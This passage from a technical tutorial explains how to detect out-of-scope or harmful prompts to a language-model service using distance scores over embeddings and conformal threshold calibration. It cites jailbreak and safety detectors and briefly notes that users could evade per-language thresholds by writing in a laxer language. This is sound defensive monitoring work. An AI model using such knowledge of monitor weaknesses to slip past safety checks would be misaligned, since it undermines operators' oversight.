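The subtraction helped most with near-OOD text. For a summarisation model trained on BBC articles, it raised AUROC from 0.65 to 0.83 on articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, and from 0.97 to nearly 1 on informal stories from Reddit. For a translation model, the subtraction lowered AUROC on legal text from 0.51 to 0.39. Ren and colleagues suggest that this text shares so many words with the training domain that it isn't really out of distribution.

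The score's behavior far from all the data depends on the two covariance matrices. If they are equal, the squared terms in x cancel and the score is linear in x. In one dimension, with a variance of 1, a reference mean of 0 and a background mean of 10, the score is x² − (x − 10)² = 20x − 100. A prompt at the reference mean scores −100, while a prompt at −50, which is 50 standard deviations away, scores −1,100 and looks more acceptable. With equal covariances, the relative distance has the same form as a linear classifier that separates the domain from the background, and both can accept prompts far from all the data. Ren and colleagues also trained such a classifier. It reached 0.997 on the CNN and Daily Mail articles but mostly failed to separate near-OOD from far-OOD text, which the relative distance did well.

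The simplified relative Mahalanobis distance, which served in the 2022 experiment on helpful and harmful prompts, needs no second dataset. It subtracts a distance that uses only the variances:

(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) − (x − μ)ᵀ Σ_diag⁻¹ (x − μ).

Σ_diag is Σ with every entry off the diagonal set to zero. In the example with a covariance of 0.9, the second term is 2 for both points, so (1, 1) scores 1.05 − 2 = −0.95 and (1, −1) scores 20 − 2 = 18. The score therefore measures how much a prompt breaks the correlations among dimensions, but it does not always grow with distance from the mean. The point (10, 10) scores about −95, far below the mean's score of 0. If the dimensions are uncorrelated, as in the example with variances of 4 and 0.25, every point scores 0. An operator who uses this score should also use an ordinary distance to catch extreme inputs.

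### Many dimensions, few prompts

Every Mahalanobis variant depends on an estimate of Σ, and the estimate is poor unless there are many more reference prompts than dimensions. In an extreme case, two prompts in two dimensions, at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), vary only along one diagonal line. The variance perpendicular to that line is 0, and the distance formula divides by the variance. The estimate has no inverse for the same reason whenever n is no larger than d, because n vectors measured from their own mean sum to zero and so span at most n − 1 dimensions.

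Having slightly more prompts than dimensions makes the inverse exist but not reliable. Some directions show too little variance by chance, and dividing by it magnifies harmless departures. The reference prompts themselves give no warning, because their squared distances from their own mean average exactly d, however few there are. For Gaussian data, the expected squared distance of a new acceptable prompt is d(n + 1)/(n − d − 2). With 1,024 dimensions, this gives:

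| Reference prompts | Average squared distance of the reference prompts | Average squared distance of new acceptable prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1,100 | 1,024 | 15,235 |
| 2,048 | 1,024 | 2,053 |
| 10,240 | 1,024 | 1,138 |
| 40,000 | 1,024 | 1,051 |

With 2,048 reference prompts, new acceptable prompts appear twice as far away as the reference prompts do. A threshold set on a separate calibration set accounts for this difference, but one taken from theory does not. Calibration cannot correct the ranking of prompts by distance, because the errors vary by direction.

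**Shrinkage** replaces Σ with Σ + λI, where I is the identity matrix and λ is a small positive number. This adds λ to the variance in every direction, so none is zero and the inverse always exists. With variances of 4 and 0.25 and λ = 1, the Mahalanobis distances of (2, 0) and (0, 2) change from 1 and 4 to 0.89 and 1.79. As λ grows, the ranking approaches that of Euclidean distance. The operator can choose λ without any outliers by setting aside some reference prompts, fitting the Gaussian to the rest, and picking the λ that gives the held-out prompts the highest probability.

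Some researchers instead use a pseudo-inverse, which inverts Σ only in the directions that have some variance. *Contrastive Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pretrained Transformers* (Zhou, Liu and Chen, 2021) defines its Mahalanobis score this way. A pseudo-inverse always exists, but the resulting distance can be misleading. With reference prompts at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), a new prompt at (5, −5) gets a distance of 0, because it differs from the mean only in the direction that the pseudo-inverse leaves out. Shrinkage with λ = 0.1 gives it a squared distance of 500. The use of a pseudo-inverse may also explain why Mahalanobis distance scored exactly 0.5 with one example per class in *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?* Each example is then its own class mean, so the shared covariance is a matrix of zeros and a pseudo-inverse gives every prompt the same distance.

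**Dimension reduction** lowers d. For example, the operator can project the vectors onto the first few hundred principal axes and compute the distance there. *TrajGuard* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines both remedies in a detector that follows a model's activations while the model writes an answer. The detector projects the activations to fewer dimensions, adds λI to the covariance, and fits the benign Gaussian to 8,000 instructions.

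But outliers may not stand out along the axes where acceptable prompts vary most. In Podolskiy and colleagues' data, the contributions yᵢ²/λᵢ of out-of-scope requests stood out only from about the 150th axis onward, after the axes that captured the differences between the 150 classes. Keeping only the first 150 axes would therefore have removed the signal. In their tests, a partial Mahalanobis distance that dropped the leading axes performed about as well as the full one. The pattern appeared only after fine-tuning, so an operator with a general embedding model has to check which axes reveal outliers.

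**Vector normalisation** divides each vector by its length before the operator estimates μ and Σ. This often makes the Gaussian assumption more accurate, but it does not help with a shortage of prompts. In many dimensions, Gaussian vectors with a given mean and covariance should all have nearly the same length. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) found that lengths in several image models varied much more, both between and within classes, so the distance score depended largely on length. Detectors treated images with short vectors as familiar whatever they showed, which explains why detectors of this kind sometimes accept plain black pictures.

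Normalising consistently improved detection across the 44 image models tested. It halved the mismatch between the class variances and the shared estimate in one model, where that mismatch had been largest, and left it unchanged in another whose vectors already behaved almost as the formula assumes. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) notes that normalising has no settings to tune. However, it discards any information that the vectors' length carries, and the evidence comes from images, so it is worth testing on prompts before relying on it.

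*Beyond Mahalanobis-Based Scores for Textual OOD Detection* (Colombo, Gomes and colleagues, 2022) avoids the inverse altogether by using data depth, a measure of how central a point is. The method projects all the vectors onto many random directions. For each direction, it finds the share of reference prompts on either side of the new one and keeps the smaller share. The average over directions is the depth, and a low depth suggests an outlier. In tests on text classifiers, the method improved AUROC by about 3 percentage points over earlier ones, although it also averaged the vectors from all layers, which may account for part of the gain. The smaller share is 0 whenever the new prompt lies beyond every reference prompt in a direction, no matter how far beyond, so depth cannot distinguish far from very far. The method also needs a separate reference distribution for each class. With a single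 distribution for the example with two clusters, the empty point at (0, 0) would have half the prompts on either side in almost every direction and would count as the most central point.

### One-class models on top of the distances

A detector that computes several of these scores, perhaps from more than one embedding model, has to combine them. A one-class model can do this by learning which combinations of scores are normal for acceptable prompts. Ganguly and colleagues use this method in their detector.

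A common choice is the one-class support vector machine. Let u be the list of scores for a new prompt and uᵢ the list for reference prompt i. The model computes

f(u) = ρ − the sum over i of aᵢ exp(−γ‖u − uᵢ‖²),

and f(u) is higher when fewer reference prompts have similar scores. Training sets the weights aᵢ, most of which end up as zero, and the offset ρ. The operator sets γ. If it is too large, the model accepts only near-copies of score lists it has seen, and if it is too small, it blurs separate groups together. A mixture of several Gaussians can do the same job.

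When computing nearest-neighbour distances for the reference prompts, the operator has to exclude each prompt from its own list of neighbours. Otherwise the distances come out too small, as they do when the calibration and reference sets overlap. A one-class model responds to unusual scores in either direction, so a higher output from it doesn't necessarily mean that a prompt is farther away. It may flag a message that lies unusually close to the reference set, such as a word-for-word copy of the shop's most common question.

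### What the scores cost

For a representation with 1,024 dimensions and a reference set of 40,000 prompts, the approximate costs are as follows.

| Score | Numbers to store | Multiplications per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean or cosine distance to the mean | 1 thousand | 1 thousand |
| Mahalanobis distance, one mean or 20 class means | 1 million | 1 million |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 2 million | 2 million |
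| k-th nearest neighbour, checking every reference prompt | 41 million | 41 million |

These computations are all small compared with running a language model, which takes billions of multiplications per token. Colombo and colleagues object that inverting Σ takes a number of steps proportional to d³. That is about a billion steps here, but the operator inverts Σ only once for each version of the reference set. The instability of the inverse is the more serious objection. For nearest neighbours, Sun and colleagues point to approximate search software that takes milliseconds even with billions of stored images. The nearest-neighbour method does require the detector to store a vector for every reference prompt, which may be a concern if the prompts came from customers.

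### Evidence from intent data and images

The early results on text come from intent data, collections of short requests sorted by what the user wants. In January 2021, Podolskiy and colleagues compared scores on three such datasets, using small language models fine-tuned to classify the in-scope requests. Mahalanobis distance with one mean per class did best on all three. On the dataset with 150 intents, it missed 7% of out-of-scope requests when it accepted 95% of in-scope ones, compared with 12.5% for a standard baseline, the classifier's confidence in its top answer. Euclidean distance did much worse than every Mahalanobis variant.

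Fine-tuning had arranged the vectors almost ideally for this formula. The class means were nearly perpendicular and nearly equal in length, and each request lay close to the mean of its class. With vectors from an older kind of network that lacked this structure, Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of only 0.87 on one dataset, compared with 0.94 for the confidence baseline. The results therefore support using the formula with vectors arranged this way, and are only weak evidence about how well it works with frozen models.

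Results for nearest neighbours are also mixed on image data. Sun and colleagues report that nearest neighbours missed 29% of outliers on average and Mahalanobis distance missed 38%, when both accepted 95% of familiar images. But Mahalanobis distance did better on three of the five outlier sets. It missed 9% of photographs of house numbers, compared with 28% for nearest neighbours, but 84% of photographs of places, compared with 48%. Changing how they trained the underlying model lowered the nearest-neighbour average to 11%, a larger improvement than switching from Mahalanobis distance to nearest neighbours had brought.

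### Evidence from a current comparison

Li and colleagues compared detectors on a frozen Llama-2-7B in June 2026. The table gives AUROC for two distances and for a linear readout, which is a classifier they trained on the model's activations using some out-of-scope examples.

| In-scope text | Mahalanobis | Cosine | Linear readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (far boundary) | 0.999 | 0.996 | 1.000 |
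| Newsgroup posts | 1.000 | 0.866 | 0.986 |
| Banking requests | 0.799 | 0.534 | 1.000 |
| Travel requests | 0.861 | 0.636 | 1.000 |
| 38 kinds of request from bank customers, against 39 others | 0.671 | 0.418 | 0.958 |

Mahalanobis distance separates film reviews from unrelated text almost perfectly, but when it has to separate similar kinds of banking request, it ranks the wrong message as farther out in about a third of pairs. The readout looks much better on the banking requests, but it had two advantages besides its form. It learned from known outliers, and it used the layer that best separated them, while the distances used the final layer.

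In a second experiment, Li and colleagues computed every score from the same selected layer, and the order reversed. Mahalanobis distance reached 0.70 on the fine boundary, distance from the main PCA axes 0.62, nearest neighbours 0.60 and the linear readout 0.45, which is worse than guessing. The description of the two set-ups does not explain why the readout's score fell so far. It may have fallen because the outliers the readout learned from resembled the test outliers less closely. The figure of 0.958 is best treated as what a readout can achieve when its training examples suit the test. The distances still missed most of the out-of-scope requests. Mahalanobis distance detected the most, at the 18% mentioned earlier, and nearest neighbours detected only 9%.

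### The disagreement over cosine distance

Cosine distance comes last in every row of that table, though the gap is negligible on film reviews. Yet *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, a May 2024 conference paper, concluded that a simple cosine score outperformed the other detectors on large language models. The disagreement is puzzling because both studies used Llama-family models, the smallest with 7 billion parameters, and both included film reviews, newsgroup posts, and banking and travel requests.

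The cosine score's 0.418 on the fine boundary may be a mistake, because Li and colleagues report the same pair of figures there for the energy score, an unrelated method based on the model's output.

The word "cosine" probably refers to different scores in the two studies. The 2024 study uses Zhou and colleagues' score, which is the negative of the highest cosine similarity between the new prompt and any single validation example. This is a nearest-neighbour score with k = 1, and it works even when the examples form separate clusters. Li and colleagues list only "precomputed stats" as what their cosine score requires in advance, which suggests that they compare the prompt with a mean. If a service receives dozens of kinds of request, the mean may not resemble any of them.

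The prompts also differed in format. The 2024 study wrapped each sentence in a short template that ended with a cue for the model's output, and took the vector of the last token. That token was the same for every prompt, so differences between the vectors had to come from the earlier text. If the last token is instead the final word or punctuation mark of the message, it can strongly affect the vector's direction. Mahalanobis distance, unlike cosine distance, can discount this variation if the reference prompts show it too.

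The 2024 result is also narrower than its headline claim. With frozen models and all the available reference data, Mahalanobis distance had the higher AUROC in ten of the sixteen combinations of model and dataset, cosine distance in five, and they tied in one. Most of the differences were tiny. Cosine distance did better on banking and travel requests with the two largest models, but its clear advantage came with very little data. With five examples per class and a fine-tuned model, it scored 0.96 on banking requests, compared with 0.86 for Mahalanobis distance. One would expect this, since Σ is hard to estimate from so few examples.

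The researchers attribute cosine distance's success to the geometry of large models. The average cosine similarity between pairs of sentences was 0.999 in RoBERTa, an older and smaller model, and about 0.5 in LLaMA-7B. In RoBERTa, nearly all sentence vectors point in almost the same direction, like (100, 1) and (100, −1). This explanation is plausible but incomplete. An average of 0.5 is still far from 0, the value for a space with no preferred direction, and cosine distance scored 0.998 even with frozen RoBERTa when the in-scope text was newsgroup posts.

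An operator's choice of distance measure depends largely on the amount of reference data. With a few dozen acceptable prompts, similarity to the nearest one is the safer start because it doesn't require estimating a covariance matrix. With several thousand, Mahalanobis distance with shrinkage and the nearest-neighbour score both take little enough compute to run on the same vectors. Comparing them is most useful on requests just outside the service's scope, because almost any of these formulas will separate film reviews from unrelated text.

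## Setting the threshold

A distance score ranks prompts, and the detector flags those that score above a threshold. The operator can set the threshold to limit the false-alarm rate, reach a target detection rate or minimise expected loss. Limiting false alarms requires only a sample of acceptable prompts, while reaching a detection rate requires examples of what the detector should catch. Minimising expected loss requires both, plus an estimate of how common bad prompts are.

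### Budget, detection rate or cost

With a false-alarm budget α, the operator picks the lowest threshold τ for which

P(s(x) > τ, given that x is acceptable) ≤ α.

Setting the threshold as low as the false-alarm budget allows avoids needless misses, but it doesn't limit how many outliers the detector misses. Magesh, Veeravalli and colleagues (2022) point out in *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* that nobody can guarantee a detection rate without some prior information about the outliers. In their example, a detector adds two independent scores, each with mean 0 and variance 1 for acceptable prompts. For some outliers, the first score's distribution shifts up by 1 and the second's shifts down by 1. The sum then has the same distribution for these outliers as for acceptable prompts, so a detector that flags 1% of acceptable prompts also catches only 1% of these outliers.

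The operator can instead fix the detection rate by collecting prompts that the detector should catch and picking the highest threshold that, say, 95% of them exceed. Benchmarks often use this rule and report the false-alarm rate at 95% detection, which *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)* (Novello, Dalmau and Andeol, 2024) defines as FPR@TPR95. That rate can be far too high for a working service. In the comparison by Li and colleagues, catching 95% of outliers with Mahalanobis distance meant flagging only 0.5% of acceptable film reviews, but 75% of travel requests and 83% of bank customers' requests that were also acceptable. The 95% detection rate also applies only to outliers like the ones collected.

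Expected cost weighs the two errors against each other. If π is the share of bad prompts, c_F the cost of a false alarm and c_M the cost of a miss, the expected cost per prompt at threshold τ is

c_F (1 − π) FPR(τ) + c_M π (1 − TPR(τ)).

The operator computes this cost for each candidate threshold and picks the threshold with the lowest cost. In the invented figures below, a false alarm costs the shop £1 and a miss costs £50.

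| Threshold | False-alarm rate | Detection rate | Cost per 10,000 messages if 1 in 100 is bad | Cost per 10,000 messages if 1 in 10,000 is bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5% | 80% | £1,495 | £510 |
| Middle | 1% | 60% | £2,099 | £120 |
| High | 0.1% | 30% | £3,510 | £45 |

The low threshold costs the least when bad messages are common and the most when they are rare, even though the detector and the two unit costs are the same. Flagging a message costs less on average than not flagging it if the probability that it is bad, given its score, exceeds c_F / (c_F + c_M), which here is 1/51, or about 2%.

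In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) note that a detector with a fixed false-alarm budget keeps raising false alarms at that rate however accurate its score becomes. If the scores of acceptable and bad prompts did not overlap, the cost rule would put the threshold in the gap and flag no acceptable prompts, while a 1% budget would still flag 1% of them. Most operators use a budget anyway, because they have plenty of acceptable prompts and few or no examples of what they want to catch.

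### Two thresholds with a review band

With one threshold, the detector treats a borderline prompt and an extreme one alike. A second threshold allows three responses: pass the prompt, send it to a person, or block it.

Let p be the probability that a prompt with a given score is bad, and let r be the cost of a review. Passing the prompt costs p·c_M on average and blocking it costs (1 − p)·c_F. If the reviewer always judges correctly, a review costs r either way. Review is therefore the cheapest response when

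r / c_M < p < 1 − r / c_F.

If a review costs £1, wrongly blocking a customer costs £20 and a miss costs £50, the shop should review messages for which p lies between 2% and 95%. This band is wide because a review costs much less than either mistake. The band disappears once r / c_M + r / c_F reaches 1. If p rises with the score, the band's two limits correspond to two thresholds on the score.

An operator without examples of unacceptable messages can't estimate p but can choose a false-alarm rate for each of the two thresholds. With a rate of 2% for the lower threshold and 0.1% for the upper one, 10,000 acceptable messages a day produce about 190 reviews and 10 wrongful blocks. The number of reviewers limits how low the lower threshold can be set.

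### Why a textbook cutoff fails

An operator can set a threshold on the squared Mahalanobis distance D² without a calibration set if acceptable vectors are Gaussian and the operator knows their true mean and covariance. D², the sum of yᵢ²/λᵢ over the principal axes, is then the sum of the squares of d independent standard normal variables, so it follows the chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom, which has mean d and variance 2d.

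For d = 1,024, D² has a mean of 1,024 and a standard deviation of √2,048, or about 45. A normal approximation puts the 99% point at 1,024 + 2.33 × 45 ≈ 1,129. The exact value is about 1,132, which is higher because the distribution has a longer tail on the right. Flagging every prompt with D² above 1,132 should give a false alarm rate of 1%.

In practice the operator has only estimates of the mean and covariance, which raise the average D² of new acceptable prompts from d to d(n + 1)/(n − d − 2), as noted earlier. With n = 10,000 reference prompts, the increase has two sources:

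- The estimated mean misses the true one by a random amount. This multiplies the average D² of a new prompt by (n + 1)/n, which is 1.0001 and hardly matters.
- The inverse of the estimated covariance is too large on average. A one-dimensional case shows why. If the true variance is 1 and the estimate is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5, the estimate is right on average, but its inverse averages (2 + 0.67)/2 ≈ 1.33. For Gaussian data in d dimensions, the inverse is too large by a factor of n/(n − d − 2) on average, which here is 10,000/8,974 ≈ 1.114.

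Together they raise the average to 1,024 × 10,001/8,974 ≈ 1,141, which is above the cutoff of 1,132. The standard deviation is about 53, so the detector flags about 56% of acceptable prompts instead of 1%.

Setting the cutoff from the reference prompts' own squared distances doesn't help, because these always average exactly d, here 1,024. (Their sum is n times the trace of Σ⁻¹Σ, the d × d identity matrix, and that trace is d.) For Gaussian data, the 99th percentile of these distances is about 1,126, and a threshold there would flag about 61% of new acceptable prompts.

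More reference prompts reduce the error slowly:

| Reference prompts | Average D² of new acceptable prompts | Share flagged at a cutoff of 1,132 |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 2,053 | practically all |
| 10,000 | 1,141 | 56% |
| 40,000 | 1,051 | 4.5% |
| 100,000 | 1,035 | 1.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,025 | 1.1% |

These figures still assume Gaussian vectors, and no amount of data will correct a wrong assumption about their shape.

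*Hiding in Plain Text* (Farzam, Behabahani et al., 2026) tries to detect jailbreaks that hide a harmful request in an innocent-looking story. It trains a small network to extract a vector for how a prompt frames its request, and estimates the vector's mean and covariance from about 1,200 benign prompts. The score is a squared distance that leaves out the leading axes, which carry 80% of the variance, and the threshold is the 95th percentile under the chi-squared approximation. With 1,200 reference prompts, even a 100-dimensional Mahalanobis distance with a 95% chi-squared cutoff would flag about 18% of new acceptable prompts instead of 5%.

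Farzam and colleagues report accuracy and F1 (a measure that combines the detection rate with the share of flags that are correct), which together imply a false-alarm rate. If half of their test prompts were harmful, the version that reads the last layer flagged a few per cent of benign prompts on Mistral-7B (accuracy 0.79, F1 0.74) and around 80% on Llama-2-7B (accuracy 0.58, F1 0.70). Estimation error and non-Gaussian vectors could both contribute to a gap that large. The nominal 5% was not a usable guide to the detector's false-alarm rate on a particular model.

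### Reading the threshold off the calibration set

A calibration set makes these assumptions unnecessary. The operator proceeds as follows:

1. Fix the representation, the reference set and the formula for the score, without using any calibration prompt.
2. Score the n calibration prompts and sort the scores from highest to lowest.
3. Compute α(n + 1) and round it down to a whole number l.
4. Use the l-th largest score as the threshold τ, and flag a new prompt if its score is above τ.

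With 999 calibration prompts and a budget of 1%, l is 10, so the threshold is the tenth largest score. In the 1,024-dimensional example, it would be around 1,270, well above the textbook value of 1,132. With fewer than 99 calibration prompts, l is 0 for a 1% budget and the detector can't flag anything.

The conformal p-value expresses the same rule as a number for each prompt:

p(x) = (1 + the number of calibration prompts that score at least s(x)) / (n + 1).

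If 4 of the 999 calibration prompts score at least as high as a new message, its p-value is 5/1,000 = 0.005. If 24 do, it is 0.025. The detector flags a prompt when p(x) ≤ α, so with a 1% budget it flags the first message and passes the second. This rule gives the same result as the sorted list, because p(x) ≤ α exactly when fewer than l calibration scores are at least s(x), which means that s(x) is above the l-th largest.

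The p-value is convenient because its scale is the same for every score. An operator can replace Mahalanobis distance with a nearest-neighbour distance, recompute the calibration scores, and keep the cutoff of 0.01. A p-value of 0.005 means that about 0.5% of acceptable prompts look at least as unusual as this one, not that this prompt has a 0.5% chance of being acceptable. Magesh and colleagues note that a large p-value isn't evidence that a prompt is acceptable either.

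The direction of the inequality in the p-value formula is easy to get wrong. Bates and colleagues count the calibration points that score at or below the new one, because their scores are low for outliers. Novello and colleagues print the same inequality, but their scores are high for outliers, so the formula as printed would give outliers the largest p-values.

### Why the average false-alarm rate is right

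The guarantee requires the calibration prompts and a new acceptable prompt to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them doesn't change their joint distribution. Prompts drawn independently from the same distribution are exchangeable, but calibration prompts from January and live prompts from July may not be, in which case the guarantee no longer holds.

To prove this, suppose first that no two scores are equal. By exchangeability, the new prompt's score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all n + 1 scores. The detector flags the prompt only if its score is among the top l, which has probability l/(n + 1). This is at most α because l is at most α(n + 1). Ties can only lower the probability, since the detector flags only scores strictly above τ.

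The proof does not depend on the formula for the score. A poor distance measure gets the same false-alarm rate as a good one but misses more outliers. Li and colleagues provide a check, with the false-alarm rate set at about 5%. Five scores each flagged 5 to 6% of held-out film reviews from the same source as the calibration data, but they differed widely in how many outliers they caught.

The "+1" in the formulas corrects a small bias. A simpler rule is to use the smallest threshold that at least 99% of the calibration scores do not exceed. With 1,000 scores, this is the eleventh largest, which gives an average false-alarm rate of 11/1,001, or 1.1%. The bound that Li and colleagues state for their own threshold, α + 1/(n + 1), is loose enough to cover this one too. The difference is negligible with thousands of calibration prompts, but with 100 prompts and a 1% budget, the simpler rule gives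 an average false-alarm rate of almost 2%.

### What one calibration set guarantees

The average in this proof is taken over calibration sets as well as new prompts. An operator has only one calibration set, and if it is an unlucky one, the threshold will be too low for as long as the detector uses it. As Bates and colleagues explain, the guarantee holds on average across many operators with different calibration sets, and may not satisfy any one of them.

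The size of this risk follows from a known distribution. For any score s, let U(s) be the share of all acceptable prompts that score above it. If there are no ties, U is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 for a random acceptable prompt. The calibration prompts therefore supply n independent uniform numbers, and the l-th largest score has the l-th smallest U. But U(τ) is, by definition, the true false-alarm rate at threshold τ. The l-th smallest of n independent uniform numbers follows a Beta distribution:

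true false-alarm rate ~ Beta(l, n + 1 − l).

Its mean is l/(n + 1), as before. Vovk published the result in 2012, and Bates and colleagues applied it to outlier detection in April 2021. The result requires the calibration prompts to be independent, which is a slightly stronger condition than exchangeability, so a hundred messages from one customer don't count as a hundred independent prompts.

Novello and colleagues confirmed the distribution on photographs of house numbers. They split about 530,000 images into 53 calibration sets of 10,000, used each set to choose a threshold for a 10% false-alarm budget, and measured the actual rate on the remaining images. The 53 rates varied around 10% almost exactly as the formula predicts, with a standard deviation of about 0.3 percentage points.

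There is also a way to compute the probabilities without the Beta distribution. The true rate exceeds some value q exactly when fewer than l of the n calibration prompts belong to the highest-scoring share q of all acceptable prompts, so

P(true rate > q) = P(Binomial(n, q) ≤ l − 1).

For n = 999 and l = 10, the true rate averages 1%, with a 5% chance that it exceeds about 1.6%. To be more certain of staying within the budget, the operator can lower l, which raises the threshold. With l = 5, the average falls to 0.5%, and the true rate has about a 97% chance of being at most 1%. Reehorst and Schniter (2025) give a procedure for choosing l in *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection*. The operator sets a budget α and an acceptable risk δ of exceeding it, and a search finds the largest l for which the true rate is at most α with probability at least 1 − δ.

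The table compares the two rules for a 1% budget.

| Calibration prompts | l for an average of 1% | Rate that the detector has a 5% chance of exceeding | Largest l for 95% confidence in 1% or less | Average rate with that l |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 1 | 3.0% | none | – |
| 299 | 3 | 2.1% | 1 | 0.33% |
| 999 | 10 | 1.6% | 5 | 0.50% |
| 4,999 | 50 | 1.2% | 39 | 0.78% |
| 9,999 | 100 | 1.2% | 84 | 0.84% |

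A small calibration set leads to more missed detections. With 299 prompts, an operator who wants 95% confidence of staying within the allowed false-positive rate has to use the highest calibration score as the threshold, and the actual rate then averages only a third of the allowed rate. One strange calibration prompt can also determine the threshold. With 9,999 prompts, the safety margin causes few extra missed detections.

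Bates and colleagues show that the relative spread of the true rate is roughly proportional to 1/√(nα), where nα is the number of calibration prompts expected above the threshold. For the same relative precision, a budget of 0.1% therefore requires ten times as many calibration prompts as a budget of 1%. It requires at least 2,995 for 95% confidence that the true rate is within budget. An upper threshold that blocks prompts outright often has a budget this small, so it may determine the size of the calibration set for the whole system.

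### A bound that covers every threshold

Some analyses use the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality instead of the Beta distribution. It bounds the largest gap, over all thresholds at once, between the share of calibration scores above a threshold and the true share. With probability at least 1 − δ, that gap is no more than

√(ln(2/δ) / (2n)).

For n = 999 and δ = 5%, the bound is √(3.69/1,998) ≈ 0.043, or 4.3 percentage points, so a threshold set for 1% false alarms guarantees only a rate of at most 5.3%. Chen, Kur and colleagues use this bound in the theory for their detector. The bound can't guarantee a rate of 1% until n exceeds about 18,400, because the margin alone is at least 1 percentage point up to then. The Beta distribution can support the same guarantee with 299 prompts.

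The bound is loose at the 1% tail, where detectors operate, because the same margin has to hold at every point in the distribution. The share of 999 calibration scores above a fixed point has a standard deviation of 1.6 percentage points in the middle of the distribution, but only 0.3 at the 1% tail.

The Beta calculation assumes that the operator chose l in advance. If the operator instead tries several thresholds and picks one after seeing how many prompts each would flag, the stated confidence no longer applies, and the operator needs a bound that covers all thresholds. Bates and colleagues construct adjustments that do this but stay tight for small p-values. With 1,000 calibration points and 90% confidence, one of them turns a p-value of 0.025 into about 0.038, and the smallest possible p-value, 0.001, into about 0.005. The DKW margin would turn that smallest value into about 0.04, so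 an operator with a 1% budget could never flag a prompt.

### Several scores, or a batch of prompts

A detector that computes several scores could set a separate threshold for each and flag a prompt if any score exceeds its threshold. With five scores, each allowed a 1% false-alarm rate, the total rate can reach 5%. Allowing each score only 0.2% keeps the total at or below 1%, but requires more calibration data.

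Magesh and colleagues use a more elaborate rule that works however the scores depend on one another. With K scores, it flags a prompt if, for any i, the i-th smallest of the prompt's p-values is at most αi/(C·K). The constant C is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K, multiplied by a safety factor for the use of a single calibration set. With five scores, an allowed false-alarm rate α of 1% and a safety factor of 2, a prompt with only one extreme score is flagged only if that score's p-value is about 0.0004 or lower, which is impossible with fewer than about 2,300 calibration prompts. But combining scores gives the rule more ways to catch an outlier. In one of their image tests, with 10% false alarms, Mahalanobis distance from a single layer caught between 83% and 91% of outliers, depending on the dataset they came from, while eleven scores together caught 97% to 98%.

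Reehorst and Schniter instead merge the scores into one number and calibrate only that number, which is the simpler design for most operators. Extra scores then require no additional calibration data, because the proof above applies to any formula fixed in advance. The merged number could be the smallest of the individual p-values, as long as the operator computes these from one set of prompts and calibrates the result on another.

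When prompts don't have to be checked immediately, as in a nightly review of conversations, the operator can limit the share of flags that are false alarms instead of the share of acceptable prompts flagged. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the m p-values in the batch, finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest is at most kα/m, and flags the prompts with the k smallest p-values. Bates and colleagues prove that the procedure remains valid with conformal p-values, even though these all depend on the same calibration set. Averaged over batches and calibration sets, at most a share α of the flags are then false alarms. But the calibration set has to be large. With 999 calibration prompts, no p-value can be below 0.001, so in a batch of 1,000 with α = 10%, the procedure flags either at least ten prompts or none.

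### Thresholds for languages and user groups

When the overall false-alarm rate is 1%, the rate for some users can be much higher. If 90% of the shop's messages are in English and 10% in Japanese, false-alarm rates of 0.2% for English and 8.2% for Japanese average to 1%. The threshold is calibrated correctly overall, but a message in Japanese is 41 times as likely to be wrongly flagged as one in English.

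Chen, Kur and colleagues found differences of this kind in activations of Llama-3-8B, taken at the end of the model's answer rather than at the end of the prompt. They sorted safe examples into clusters and scored each new example by its distance from the nearest cluster's centre. They then set a single threshold to give 5% false alarms overall. Of the 98 clusters with at least ten safe examples, 71 had no false alarms, while in 7 the threshold flagged more than half of the safe examples. An algorithm found these clusters, but an overall rate can hide large differences between languages or groups of customers in the same way.

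The remedy is to calibrate each group separately. The operator collects n_g acceptable prompts from group g, computes l_g from n_g, and uses the l_g-th largest score as that group's threshold. The proof then holds and the Beta distribution applies within each group, if its calibration prompts and future prompts are exchangeable. The software must also assign prompts to groups the same way during calibration and use. If a language detector labels short Danish messages as Norwegian, the calibration data should contain the same mistakes.

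The main drawback is the amount of data needed. Collecting 999 calibration prompts for each of twenty languages requires almost 20,000 in total. For a language that makes up 0.5% of traffic, collecting 999 prompts takes about 200,000 messages. Dividing each language into three types of customer creates sixty groups. If the operator also wants 95% confidence that all twenty languages stay within 1% at once, one simple method is to allow each a failure risk of 0.25% instead of 5%. This raises the minimum per language from 299 prompts to 597.

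Separate thresholds also change what the detector misses. A group whose acceptable prompts vary widely gets a higher threshold, so a bad prompt in that group has to be more unusual before the detector flags it. Users may be able to exploit this if they can choose their group, for example by writing in the language with the highest threshold.

A compromise that needs fewer prompts is to put the groups' scores on a common scale and use one threshold for all of them. The operator can subtract each group's median score and divide by its spread, estimating both from prompts outside the calibration set. A few dozen prompts are enough for a rough median, but estimating the 99th percentile takes hundreds. The formal guarantee then covers only the overall false-positive rate, but the groups' individual rates should be closer together than with unscaled scores.

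Chen, Kur and colleagues fit the scale with labelled examples instead. For each cluster they learn a multiplier and an offset for the score, using 1% of their unsafe examples and 1% of their examples from two harmless domains that the detector had never seen. For clusters with few labelled examples, the multiplier and offset stay close to values fitted to all the data. Before this correction, at a threshold set for 5% false alarms on familiar safe data, the simpler of their two detectors flagged 12% to 92% of examples from the new harmless domains, depending on the model. Afterwards it flagged at most about 4%. The labelled examples came from the same sources as the test examples, so the result is partly supervised and might not extend to a new kind of harm or a third harmless domain.

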